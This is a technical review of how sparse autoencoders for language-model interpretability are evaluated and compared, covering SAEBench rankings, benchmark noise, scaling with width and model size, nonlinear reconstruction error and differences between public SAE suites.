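The order near the top may not be stable. When Bussmann, Leask and Nanda compared SAEs at the same layer, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on delta loss only at the lowest L0. Their SAEs, however, had a quarter as many latents and twice as much training, on different text. ReLU's last place is more secure, since it was also the least faithful in several earlier comparisons.

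Loss recovered generally rises with width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents in every architecture. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, it keeps rising up to a million latents in both subject models. Neither result isolates the effect of width. SAEBench's own SAEs were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones used more compute but were probably further from convergence. The wider Gemma Scope SAEs also had more training.

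Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect of training by scoring 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many of the suite's scores reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly. They caution that a small gain in a score may still mean a large gain in quality, especially for wider SAEs.

These checkpoints probably understate what a short training run can achieve. The learning rate falls to zero over the last fifth of training, which usually improves the result. A run planned for 50 million tokens would have included this decay, but the 50-million-token checkpoint was saved before it began.

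### Why the most faithful autoencoder may not win

Matryoshka autoencoders rank fifth of seven on fidelity at low L0, but they score best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at an L0 of 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues report a lead of 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka autoencoders often lose their advantage.

Absorption shows how such a split can arise, because it can improve an SAE's position on the sparsity–fidelity frontier. Suppose the subject model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and adds a direction $t$ for the word "short". The activation for "short" is then

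$$x = s + t .$$

One SAE has a latent for $s$ and another for $t$, so it uses two latents on "short". A second SAE has a latent for $s$ and another for the sum $s+t$, so it needs only one, but its "starts with S" latent has to stay inactive on "short". If ten of 100 words that start with S are "short" and the other 90 need only $s$, the SAE with separate latents has an L0 of 1.1 and the SAE with absorption has an L0 of 1.0. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the SAE with absorption ranks better on the frontier even though its "starts with S" latent fails on a tenth of the words.

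Matryoshka training penalises absorption because the first group of latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. If the latent for "short" is outside that group, the "starts with S" latent must also be active on "short", or the group's error rises. This constraint leaves less freedom to minimise the total error, which would explain the lower fidelity.

The rankings of other architectures also vary by evaluation. Gated autoencoders recover more loss than p-annealing ones but have more absorption. ReLU autoencoders come last on five of the eight evaluations, including loss recovered, yet 65k ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 have the best single-latent probing scores of all.

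Width has mixed effects as well. Wider SAEs recover more loss and have latents that are easier to describe, but absorption gets worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR also falls with width in most architectures, but generally rises in Matryoshka. The decline persisted in most architectures when Karvonen and colleagues zeroed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, which suggests that it doesn't happen only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. ReLU SAEs improved between 16k and 65k latents, but from the lowest scores of any architecture.

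Sparsity involves a similar tradeoff. More active latents improve fidelity and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and they reduce absorption, but latents tend to be easier to describe when fewer are active. Sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peak in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, though maximising fidelity alone would favour a much higher L0. Their principal component baseline reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it uses about as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B.

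Training details can change these rankings too. In the beta version, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training recipe, ReLU had the most absorption of any architecture. They attribute the original result to the old ReLU autoencoders having many latents that never activated.

### From Gemma to Pythia

The fidelity trends in Gemma 2 2B also hold in Pythia-160M, but the scores that depend on labelled concepts follow substantially different patterns. For example, the advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on SCR disappears. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographics less robustly. An SAE can't isolate a concept that the model barely represents, but fidelity scores require only activations to reconstruct and next tokens to predict, which every language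 model has.

That explanation is plausible, but the two set-ups also differ in layer depth and relative SAE size. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through Pythia-160M, while layer 12 is a little less than halfway through Gemma 2 2B. With 65,000 latents, the expansion factor is about 85 in Pythia and 28 in Gemma. Separating these causes would require matched depths and expansion factors, preferably in several sizes of one model family.

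*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports a similar split at the same two layers. Its method fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at one. This improved loss recovered in both subject models at every sparsity tested. On SCR with 65k SAEs, the method beat standard training at every sparsity in Pythia, but in Gemma standard training was slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110. The improvement in fidelity was more consistent across the two models than the improvement in SCR.

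Results for the two Gemma 2 models are more consistent with each other. In both, wider Gemma Scope SAEs recover more loss and have latents that are easier to describe, but do worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Scores on some evaluations still depend heavily on the layer. Unlearning scores are close to zero at the latest layer tested in each model, whatever the width, while sparse probing scores are higher at later layers.

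None of this makes the raw scores comparable between subject models. The formula for SCR shows why. Let $A_{\text{biased}}$ be the accuracy of the biased probe, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ its accuracy after the latents are zeroed, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. The score is

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

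The next table uses invented accuracies for a model that represents professions well and one that represents them poorly.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| After zeroing latents | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on professions | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| SCR | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effect on SCR of one point of accuracy | 0.03 | 0.125 |

The two scores are equal, even though zeroing the latents improved accuracy by 15 points in the strong model and only 4 in the weak one. The weak model's score is nearly four times as sensitive to random error in the accuracy measured after zeroing. The loss recovered metric has the same problem because its divisor also depends on the subject model.

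Karvonen and colleagues say in an appendix that the evaluations were designed to compare different SAEs on one model, and that comparing SCR or TPP between models could mislead because probes on a weaker model start from lower accuracy. This seems right, although elsewhere they describe the SCR formula as allowing fair comparison between models. Some evaluations don't transfer to other models at all. The unlearning evaluation, for example, needs a model that can already answer the questions, and Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets.

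A safer way to use SAEBench with several language models is to run the same comparison between SAEs within each model, then compare the rankings. For the concept-based evaluations, it would also help to check first that a probe on the raw activations can detect the concept in every model.

### Noise and ground truth

Some of the evaluations are unreliable even within one subject model. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that was added to the suite after publication and uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which requires a chat model.

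To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, two SAEs have to differ by

$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the gap is significant at the 5% level.

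| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
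| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 50 latents zeroed, one SAE would need nearly double another's TPP score to be reliably better after one run. RAVEL averages two scores, one for whether the intended fact changes and one for whether the others stay the same. Each varies by almost 0.02 between seeds, but the errors mostly cancel, so the average is much steadier. Chanin also tested SAEs on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, using everything except RAVEL, and the noise followed a similar pattern.

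A second test measured how well each score distinguished SAEs during training. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ on 1.5 billion tokens, then divided each score's spread across the four SAEs by its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The fidelity scores separated these SAEs best, with ratios of 14.2 for both squared error and variance explained, 10.4 for the score based on KL divergence and 8.4 for the one based on cross-entropy. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, at most 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

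SCR and TPP also moved in the wrong direction. TPP fell during training in all four SAEs when the evaluation zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 latents. Taken at face value, these scores would favour stopping training early.

Chanin then compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed much less, varying only in how many nested reconstructions each training step included, and trained each variant from three random seeds. Squared error and variance explained ranked the four variants in the same order for every seed. On cross-entropy and KL divergence, the same variant always came first, but the rest of the order varied somewhat. On each of three other scores, SCR and TPP with 10 latents zeroed and sparse probing with one latent, a different variant came first for each seed. This would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so the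 result is consistent with those scores containing almost no information about the variants.

To test whether repeatable scores also measure the right thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a collection of artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Because these directions are known, Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched them. Sparse probing scores tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the tasks an SAE of this size should be able to solve. TPP scores had almost no correlation with it at the usual setting. SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents zeroed, but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 zeroed, an ideal SAE built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

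Sparse probing scores can be too close to the maximum to show differences between SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting single features, although their average match to the true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79. The ground-truth test covered only sparse probing, SCR and TPP, so it doesn't establish whether SAEs with lower squared error learn more accurate directions. Fidelity may be the most repeatable score in the suite but not the best measure of what an SAE has learned.

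A simpler experiment shows that some evaluations depend little on reconstruction. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL, which puts edited reconstructions back into the subject model, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Loss recovered and sparse probing can therefore disagree simply because they test different parts of the autoencoder.

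Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP, and dropping them removes two of the five wins for Matryoshka autoencoders. Noise alone is unlikely to explain their lead on SCR. With 20 latents zeroed, as in SAEBench's main results, they lead by at least 30%, while the smallest reliable gap is about 12% of the score. But it is unclear what a higher SCR score means. The wins on sparse probing and RAVEL are better evidence because those evaluations did better in the audit.

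### Equal fidelity, different latents

Fidelity can also be nearly identical for SAEs whose latents differ greatly. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder scores latent $i$ by the inner product of its direction $w_i$ with the activation, which grows with the activation's length. Naihin and Stambler replaced this with

$$\text{score}_i = c\,\lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(x, w_i) + b_i ,$$

where $x$ is the activation measured from the decoder's offset, and training sets the scale $c$, the exponent $a$ and the offset $b_i$. An exponent of 1 gives the usual inner product, and an exponent of 0 ignores length completely.

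Suppose one latent has a cosine of 0.3 with an activation of length 100, and another has a cosine of 0.6 with an activation of length 40. Ignoring the scale and offsets, the inner products are 30 and 24, so a BatchTopK autoencoder that can keep only one of them keeps the poorly aligned latent. With an exponent of 0.26 on the length, the scores are about 1.0 and 1.6, so it keeps the better-aligned latent instead.

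The main comparison used BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. One cosine version learned a single exponent, about 0.26, for all latents, and the other learned an exponent for each latent.

| | Standard | One exponent | Exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Sparse probing accuracy, 1 latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
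| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

Loss recovered was also similar, between 0.991 and 0.993. The probing gap was more than 14 points, about four times the smallest reliable gap that Chanin calculated for a single run, and it held across three training seeds.

Most of the probing gap came from latents that only one SAE had learned. Naihin and Stambler matched latents between the two SAEs if they were active on similar tokens and pointed in similar directions. About 13% of the standard SAE's latents had a match. When both SAEs were restricted to matched latents, the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. The standard SAE's unmatched latents were active mostly on the longest activations. They may still represent something useful that the eight probing datasets don't test, especially since the two kinds of SAE scored about equally on automated interpretability.

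The probing advantage depends on the subject model and the task. It was only 3.4 points in Gemma 2 2B and disappeared in the deeper layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Even on Qwen3-8B, the standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment.

The fidelity scores may not be as equal as they look. Loss recovered is crowded near 1, so SAEs scoring 0.991 and 0.993 could differ by nearly 30% in delta loss. Chanin's results suggest this difference might be repeatable, since fidelity scores separated even very similar SAEs.

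More training data doesn't necessarily remove the differences that reconstruction fidelity doesn't show. In single-latent probing on Qwen3-8B, cosine autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens beat standard ones trained on 500 million by 17.3 points at layer 9 and 8.7 points at layer 27.

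## Do larger language models need larger autoencoders?

Larger language models probably do need larger autoencoders if the number of active latents stays the same. Gao and colleagues found this in a series of models built like GPT-4, and some results on open models suggest the same. It is much less clear whether larger models need more latents per dimension. A comparison has to hold either the autoencoder's width or its expansion factor fixed, and the two choices can give opposite answers.

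### Error against width, L0 and compute

Gao and colleagues measured how error falls with the size of the autoencoder in two ways. In one, they looked for the lowest error that a given amount of training compute $C$ could buy, whether or not the autoencoder had finished learning. In the other, they trained each autoencoder until its error stopped improving, which gives the lowest error their method can reach with $n$ latents. Both curves fit a power law plus a constant:

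$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b} + e, \qquad L(n) = a'\,n^{-b'} + e' .$$

For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, they also fitted width and the number of active latents $k$ together. With their constants filled in, the law is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085} .$$

More latents reduce the first term but not the second, which is called the irreducible term. The exponent on $n$ grows with $k$, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once.

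| Active latents, $k$ | Exponent on width | Removable error at 131,072 latents | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Given these exponents, halving the removable error at $k = 32$ takes about 71 times as many latents. Because the tokens needed for convergence grow as about $n^{0.65}$, total training compute grows as about $n^{1.65}$ if compute per token is proportional to $n$. The 71-fold increase in latents would then take about 1,100 times the compute and reduce the total error only from 0.42 to 0.31.

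The law applies only when $k$ is small compared with the activation's dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, error became much less sensitive to width at $k = 512$.

The irreducible term surprised Gao and colleagues, since an arbitrarily wide autoencoder can reconstruct everything, but they kept it because the fits were substantially worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones have much smaller exponents. Making an autoencoder 64 times wider would reduce the error from a component with an exponent of 0.26, as in GPT-2 small, to 34% of its original size. With an exponent of 0.04, as for pure noise, the error would fall only to 85%. Over the widths that researchers can train, the noisy component's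 error would be hard to tell from a truly irreducible term.

### Subject models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with $k = 32$ on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, using activations from five-sixths of the way through each model. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their scaling exponent was also worse, so the gap in the number of latents grows as the target error gets lower. Gao and colleagues don't give a rule for how many latents a model of a given size needs.

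The comparison is well controlled, with one model family, one relative depth and one recipe. The obvious explanation for the result is that larger models represent more things, but they also have longer activation vectors, which makes a limit of 32 active latents more restrictive.

A rough calculation for pure noise shows how much this could matter. Suppose an activation points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, and the autoencoder has $n$ random directions and uses the $k$ closest ones. Each of these has a squared cosine of about $2\ln(n/k)/d$ with the activation. Adding them with the best common strength leaves a normalised error of about

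$$E \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2k\ln(n/k)/d} .$$

| Dimension, $d$ | Latents, $n$ | Active latents, $k$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 32,768 | 32 | 0.63 |
| 1,536 | 32,768 | 32 | 0.78 |
| 1,536 | 65,536 | 32 | 0.76 |
| 1,536 | 65,536 | 64 | 0.63 |

Doubling the dimension raises the error, and doubling the width hardly reduces it. Doubling both the width and $k$ restores the original error exactly. With $k$ held at 32, restoring it would take about a thousand times as many latents. The exponent also worsens from about 0.05 to 0.03. The formula is crude, but its exponent of 0.05 for 768 dimensions is close to the 0.04 that Gao and colleagues measured.

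So a larger model could show both effects even if its activations had no more structure than a smaller model's. The calculation shows that an experiment with fixed $k$ can't separate the effects of a richer representation from those of a longer vector. It doesn't show that vector length explains the GPT-4 result, because real activations are far from pure noise.

### Same width or same expansion factor?

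The choice of width can reverse a comparison even when $k$ is the same. In the following invented example, the large model has four times the dimension of the small one and needs twice as many latents to reach the same error. Both have an irreducible error of 0.20 and an exponent of 0.163.

| | Small model | Large model, same width | Large model, same expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
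| Latents | 131,072 | 131,072 | 524,288 |
| Expansion factor | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| Error | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The large model needs a larger autoencoder in absolute terms but a smaller one relative to its dimension. It is therefore harder to reconstruct at equal width and easier at equal expansion factor. A study must test several widths per model to report how many latents each model needs for a given error.

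Delisle and Tan's ten-model study, which held $k$ and the expansion factor fixed, offers a partial test on open models. In the Pythia family, content FVU rose steadily with size, from 0.113 in the 70M model to 0.284 in the 6.9B model, even though the largest model's SAEs had eight times as many latents as the smallest's.

That agrees with Gao and colleagues, but the comparison has two weaknesses. All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones were probably further from convergence. The ratio of active latents to dimensions also fell from 1/8 to 1/64. Content FVU hardly rose between Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

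There is less support for the claim that the exponent gets worse. Zaher and colleagues found similar exponents for the two Gemma 2 models at matched depths, although fits to so few widths could easily miss a small difference. Karvonen and colleagues found consistent fidelity trends in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. These trends show that the same changes to an autoencoder help in both models, but they don't show that both need the same width.

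### The Gemma families

The Gemma Scope suites work well for comparing model sizes because models within one Gemma generation share a tokenizer, so delta loss per token doesn't need converting to bits per byte. In their main comparison of middle layers, Lieberum and colleagues plot frontiers for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. When they discuss these frontiers, they compare the three sites but don't rank the models by size.

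For Gemma 2 27B, Gemma Scope includes SAEs only on the residual stream, at layers 10, 22 and 34, each with about 131,000 latents. The release still contains a nearly ideal set for comparing the three model sizes. Every SAE in this table is on the residual stream exactly halfway through its model and was trained on 8 billion tokens.

| Subject model | Layer, counting from zero | Latents | Expansion factor |
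|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 65,536 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 131,072 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 131,072 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 131,072 | 28.4 |

The three SAEs with 131,072 latents can be compared at equal width. The narrower 2B SAE and the 27B one can be compared at equal expansion factor, since the 27B model has exactly twice the dimension of the 2B model. Lieberum and colleagues released several sparsity levels for each combination, so both comparisons could use frontiers instead of single points. If the 27B model had the higher error at equal width and the lower error at equal expansion factor, this would be a real case of the reversal in the invented example.

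McDougall and colleagues extended the range of model sizes with Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters. At four matched depths in each model, they trained residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, and with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. They therefore matched absolute width and L0 across models, but not expansion factor. The 16,000-latent SAE has an expansion factor of about 26 in the smallest model, which has 640 dimensions, and about 3 in the largest, which has 5,376.

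McDougall and colleagues' published frontier is for the 1B model, where wider SAEs and higher L0 values improved fidelity, so it doesn't show how fidelity changes with model size. The SAEs themselves could help show this. The smallest model's expansion factor of 26 lies between those of the largest model's 64,000- and 256,000-latent SAEs, at 12 and 49, so a researcher could interpolate between them. McDougall and colleagues also trained one combination of width and L0 with several random seeds, which would help show whether a difference between model sizes exceeds the noise. Matching L0 to dimension over the whole range would be harder. An L0 of 10 in the smallest model corresponds to 84 in the largest, which again requires interpolation.

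### Do larger models reconstruct better?

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend in an appendix to *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*. Reconstruction error fell with model size across Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The paper is mainly about how SAEs arrange concepts such as months and chemical elements. They used one pretrained SAE per model, and almost everything else changed along with model size.

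| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, counting from zero | 5 (last) | 11 (last) | 19 of 26 |
| Dimension | 512 | 768 | 2,304 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Expansion factor | 64.0 | 42.7 | 28.4 |
| Share of latents active | 0.00026% | 0.0039% | 0.03% |
| L0 implied by that share | 0.09 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Mean squared error | 338–537 | 51–58 | 41–44 |

The errors are for three concepts, with the smallest of the shifts that Sun and colleagues applied to the latents in their main experiment.

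Sparsity alone could produce this order. The implied L0 is 20 for Gemma and 0.09 for Pythia, a ratio of more than 200. The Gemma value is plausible because it matches the sparsest setting in SAEBench, where this SAE comes from. The Pythia value would mean that the SAE had one active latent for every eleven or twelve tokens, so either that SAE hardly responded to the test text or the shares of active latents aren't comparable. Sun and colleagues also attribute the trend to sparsity, so their appendix shouldn't be cited as evidence that larger models are easier to reconstruct.

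The errors aren't comparable between models either, because they aren't divided by the variance of the activations. If the activations had a variance of 4,700 in Pythia and 88 in Gemma, errors of 470 and 44 would give FVUs of 0.1 and 0.5, so Pythia would have the better reconstruction despite its larger error.

The choice of layers and test prompts also weakens the comparison. Two of the SAEs are at the last layer, and Gao and colleagues moved away from the last layer of GPT-2 small because early results there were qualitatively worse. The test prompts are single words or short sentences such as "May succeeds April", which are a poor guide to reconstruction on ordinary text. With only three models, random scores would produce this order one time in six.

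A more controlled comparison reverses the order. Delisle and Tan used the same recipe for all models and measured content FVUs that rise from Pythia-70M to GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B.

### What the remaining error consists of

If larger autoencoders still leave some error, it matters whether that error comes from the subject model or the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues studied this error mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. They collected about 247,000 activations, excluding the first 200 tokens of each passage. They fitted a linear map from activation to SAE error on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest.

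The part of the error that this map can't predict is the nonlinear error. If the map explains a share $R^2$ of the error's variance, then approximately

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} = (1 - R^2)\,\mathrm{FVU} .$$

At these two layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs with similar L0 became wider, and almost all the improvement came from the linearly predictable error. Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error of SAEs with an L0 of about 60. The constant was higher than the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linearly predictable error would remain even in a very wide SAE. The total error therefore has three parts, illustrated here with invented numbers and a constant of 0.18.

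| | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Total FVU | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| $R^2$ of the linear map | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Absent features (total minus the constant) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Linear error (the constant minus nonlinear error) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Absent features are those a wider SAE would learn. The name is an interpretation, because the method doesn't identify any missing features. The boundary between absent features and linear error also depends on extrapolating beyond a million latents. If the total kept falling slowly instead of levelling off, some of the linear error would count as absent features.

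The distinction between linear and nonlinear error has some experimental support. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 16,000-latent SAE for a 9B model. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are fairly small, and neither SAE reconstructed its target well. Across 329 SAEs, a linear probe on the activation predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error less well than that of the linear error. Engels and colleagues expected the opposite if nonlinear error were a sum of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE had not learned yet.

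They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A slower algorithm for choosing the active latents, with the same decoder and the same number of latents per token, reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder's poor choices of latents therefore explain little of that error. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14% of it.

### Is nonlinear error a property of the subject model?

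Nonlinear error hardly changed over a 64-fold range of SAE widths, and it occurred at a similar depth in both Gemma models. Engels and colleagues also found that wider SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicts a larger SAE's errors well, so some activations seem to be hard for any SAE in the suite to reconstruct.

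However, nonlinear error falls as L0 rises, and L0 is a setting of the SAE. At the other tested layers, nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat with width, though fewer SAEs were available there. A subject model therefore has no single value of nonlinear error. At most, it might have a characteristic curve of nonlinear error against L0 at each layer.

Sparsity can also create nonlinear error in data that has no nonlinear structure. Suppose an activation contains one feature, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE reproduces it exactly above 0.5 but outputs zero below. The error then equals the strength up to 0.5 and is zero above that. The best straight line explains only 20% of the variance in this error, so the other 80% is nonlinear.

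Choosing latents better doesn't remove this problem if the number of active latents stays the same, because the SAE still has to drop weak features on tokens with many features. That could explain why the slower algorithm had so little effect on nonlinear error, and why a higher L0 reduces it. It doesn't obviously explain why width has so little effect, since wider SAEs can use more specialised latents.

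Later work hasn't settled the matter. If the curvature that Zaher and colleagues describe causes the residue, then the residue is partly a property of the subject model, but its size would still depend on L0 and width. McDougall and colleagues list finding truly nonlinear features among the open problems that Gemma Scope 2 might help with. A useful experiment would measure nonlinear error against L0 in several language models and in artificial activations built only from linear features. Only error beyond the level found in the artificial activations would be evidence of nonlinear structure in the language models.

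## Can published scores from different model families be compared?

Published scores from different model families mostly can't be compared. The large public suites of SAEs differ in SAE design, sparsity, training text, the tokens they leave out and sometimes even the formula for variance explained, so a gap between two published scores has many possible causes besides the language model. Some smaller sets of SAEs hold nearly everything except the language model constant, but most of them belong to a single suite.

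### The main suites

Besides the two Gemma suites, three releases matter most here. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Qwen's developers, covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a separate suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

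| Suite | Subject models | SAE design | Latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, part of 27B | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | Several per width |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32K, 128K | About 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | 32K to 128K | 50, 100 |
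| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B, 8B | JumpReLU | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 |

The suites also differ in their data.

| Suite | Training text | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 1's pretraining mix, 4 to 16 billion tokens | Start, end and padding tokens |
| Llama Scope | SlimPajama, in documents of up to 1,024 tokens | Start and end tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3's pretraining mix | Start, end and padding tokens |
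| Qwen-Scope | In-house pretraining data | Activations of extreme length |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | FineWeb-Edu, 5 to 9 billion tokens | Nothing mentioned |

It is safer to take such settings from each suite's own documentation. For example, the comparison table in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* lists 256K as the largest width in Gemma Scope 2, but McDougall and colleagues list SAEs in that suite with a million latents.

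Llama Scope and both Gemma suites rescale activations by one constant per layer and site. That doesn't affect FVU, because the constant cancels. The formula for the score can matter much more. He and colleagues define explained variance as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

which measures the error against the activation's squared length, with no mean subtracted. If $V$ is the average squared distance from the mean $\bar{x}$, pooling over tokens gives

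$$1-\mathrm{EV} = \mathrm{FVU}\cdot\frac{V}{V+\lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

At a layer where the mean's squared length equals $V$, an SAE with an FVU of 0.4 would have an explained variance of 80% by this formula and 60% by the usual one. The Qwen3-Instruct suite uses the usual formula, so the two papers' figures are different quantities with nearly the same name.

An SAE's L0 label may also differ from its L0 on other text. He et al. trained with a fixed number of active latents, then switched to a threshold chosen to give the same average number on the training text. On Wikipedia passages, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports L0 values of only 29 to 35 for six of these SAEs. Qwen-Scope limits every token to 50 or 100 active latents, whatever the text.

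### Scoring the suites on the same text

In the same paper, Delisle and Tan removed one source of disagreement by running 50 released SAEs on Wikipedia text in passages of up to 128 tokens. The rows below are for residual-stream SAEs halfway through each model.

| Subject model and layer | Latents | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 of 26 | 65,536 | 38.0 | 0.213 | 0.265 |
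| Gemma 2 9B, 21 of 42 | 16,384 | 35.1 | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 21 of 42 | 131,072 | 57.8 | 0.175 | 0.272 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 13 of 26 | 65,536 | 60.4 | 0.113 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 | 131,072 | 35.1 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 18 of 36, long activations removed | 65,536 | up to 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |

Two of these SAEs have an L0 of 35.1. The one for Gemma 2 9B has the lower total FVU, but the one for Llama has the lower content FVU. Because the Llama SAE has eight times as many latents, neither ranking is evidence about the language models.

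The wider Gemma 2 9B SAE is a better match for the Llama SAE. Both have 131,072 latents and their expansion factors are close, at 37 and 32, so only L0 differs much. Delisle and Tan also scored a Gemma SAE of this width with an L0 of 110, and its content FVU was 0.227. Extrapolating from the two Gemma points to an L0 of 35 gives a total FVU of about 0.20 and a content FVU of about 0.31. The Llama SAE scores 0.32 on both. Gemma's much lower total FVU therefore comes almost entirely from PC1, and the remaining difference in content FVU is too small to trust when the Gemma figure is extrapolated from two points.

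This is about as close as the released suites come to a fair comparison between developers, but the SAEs still differ in design and training text, and Wikipedia may resemble one training mix more than the other.

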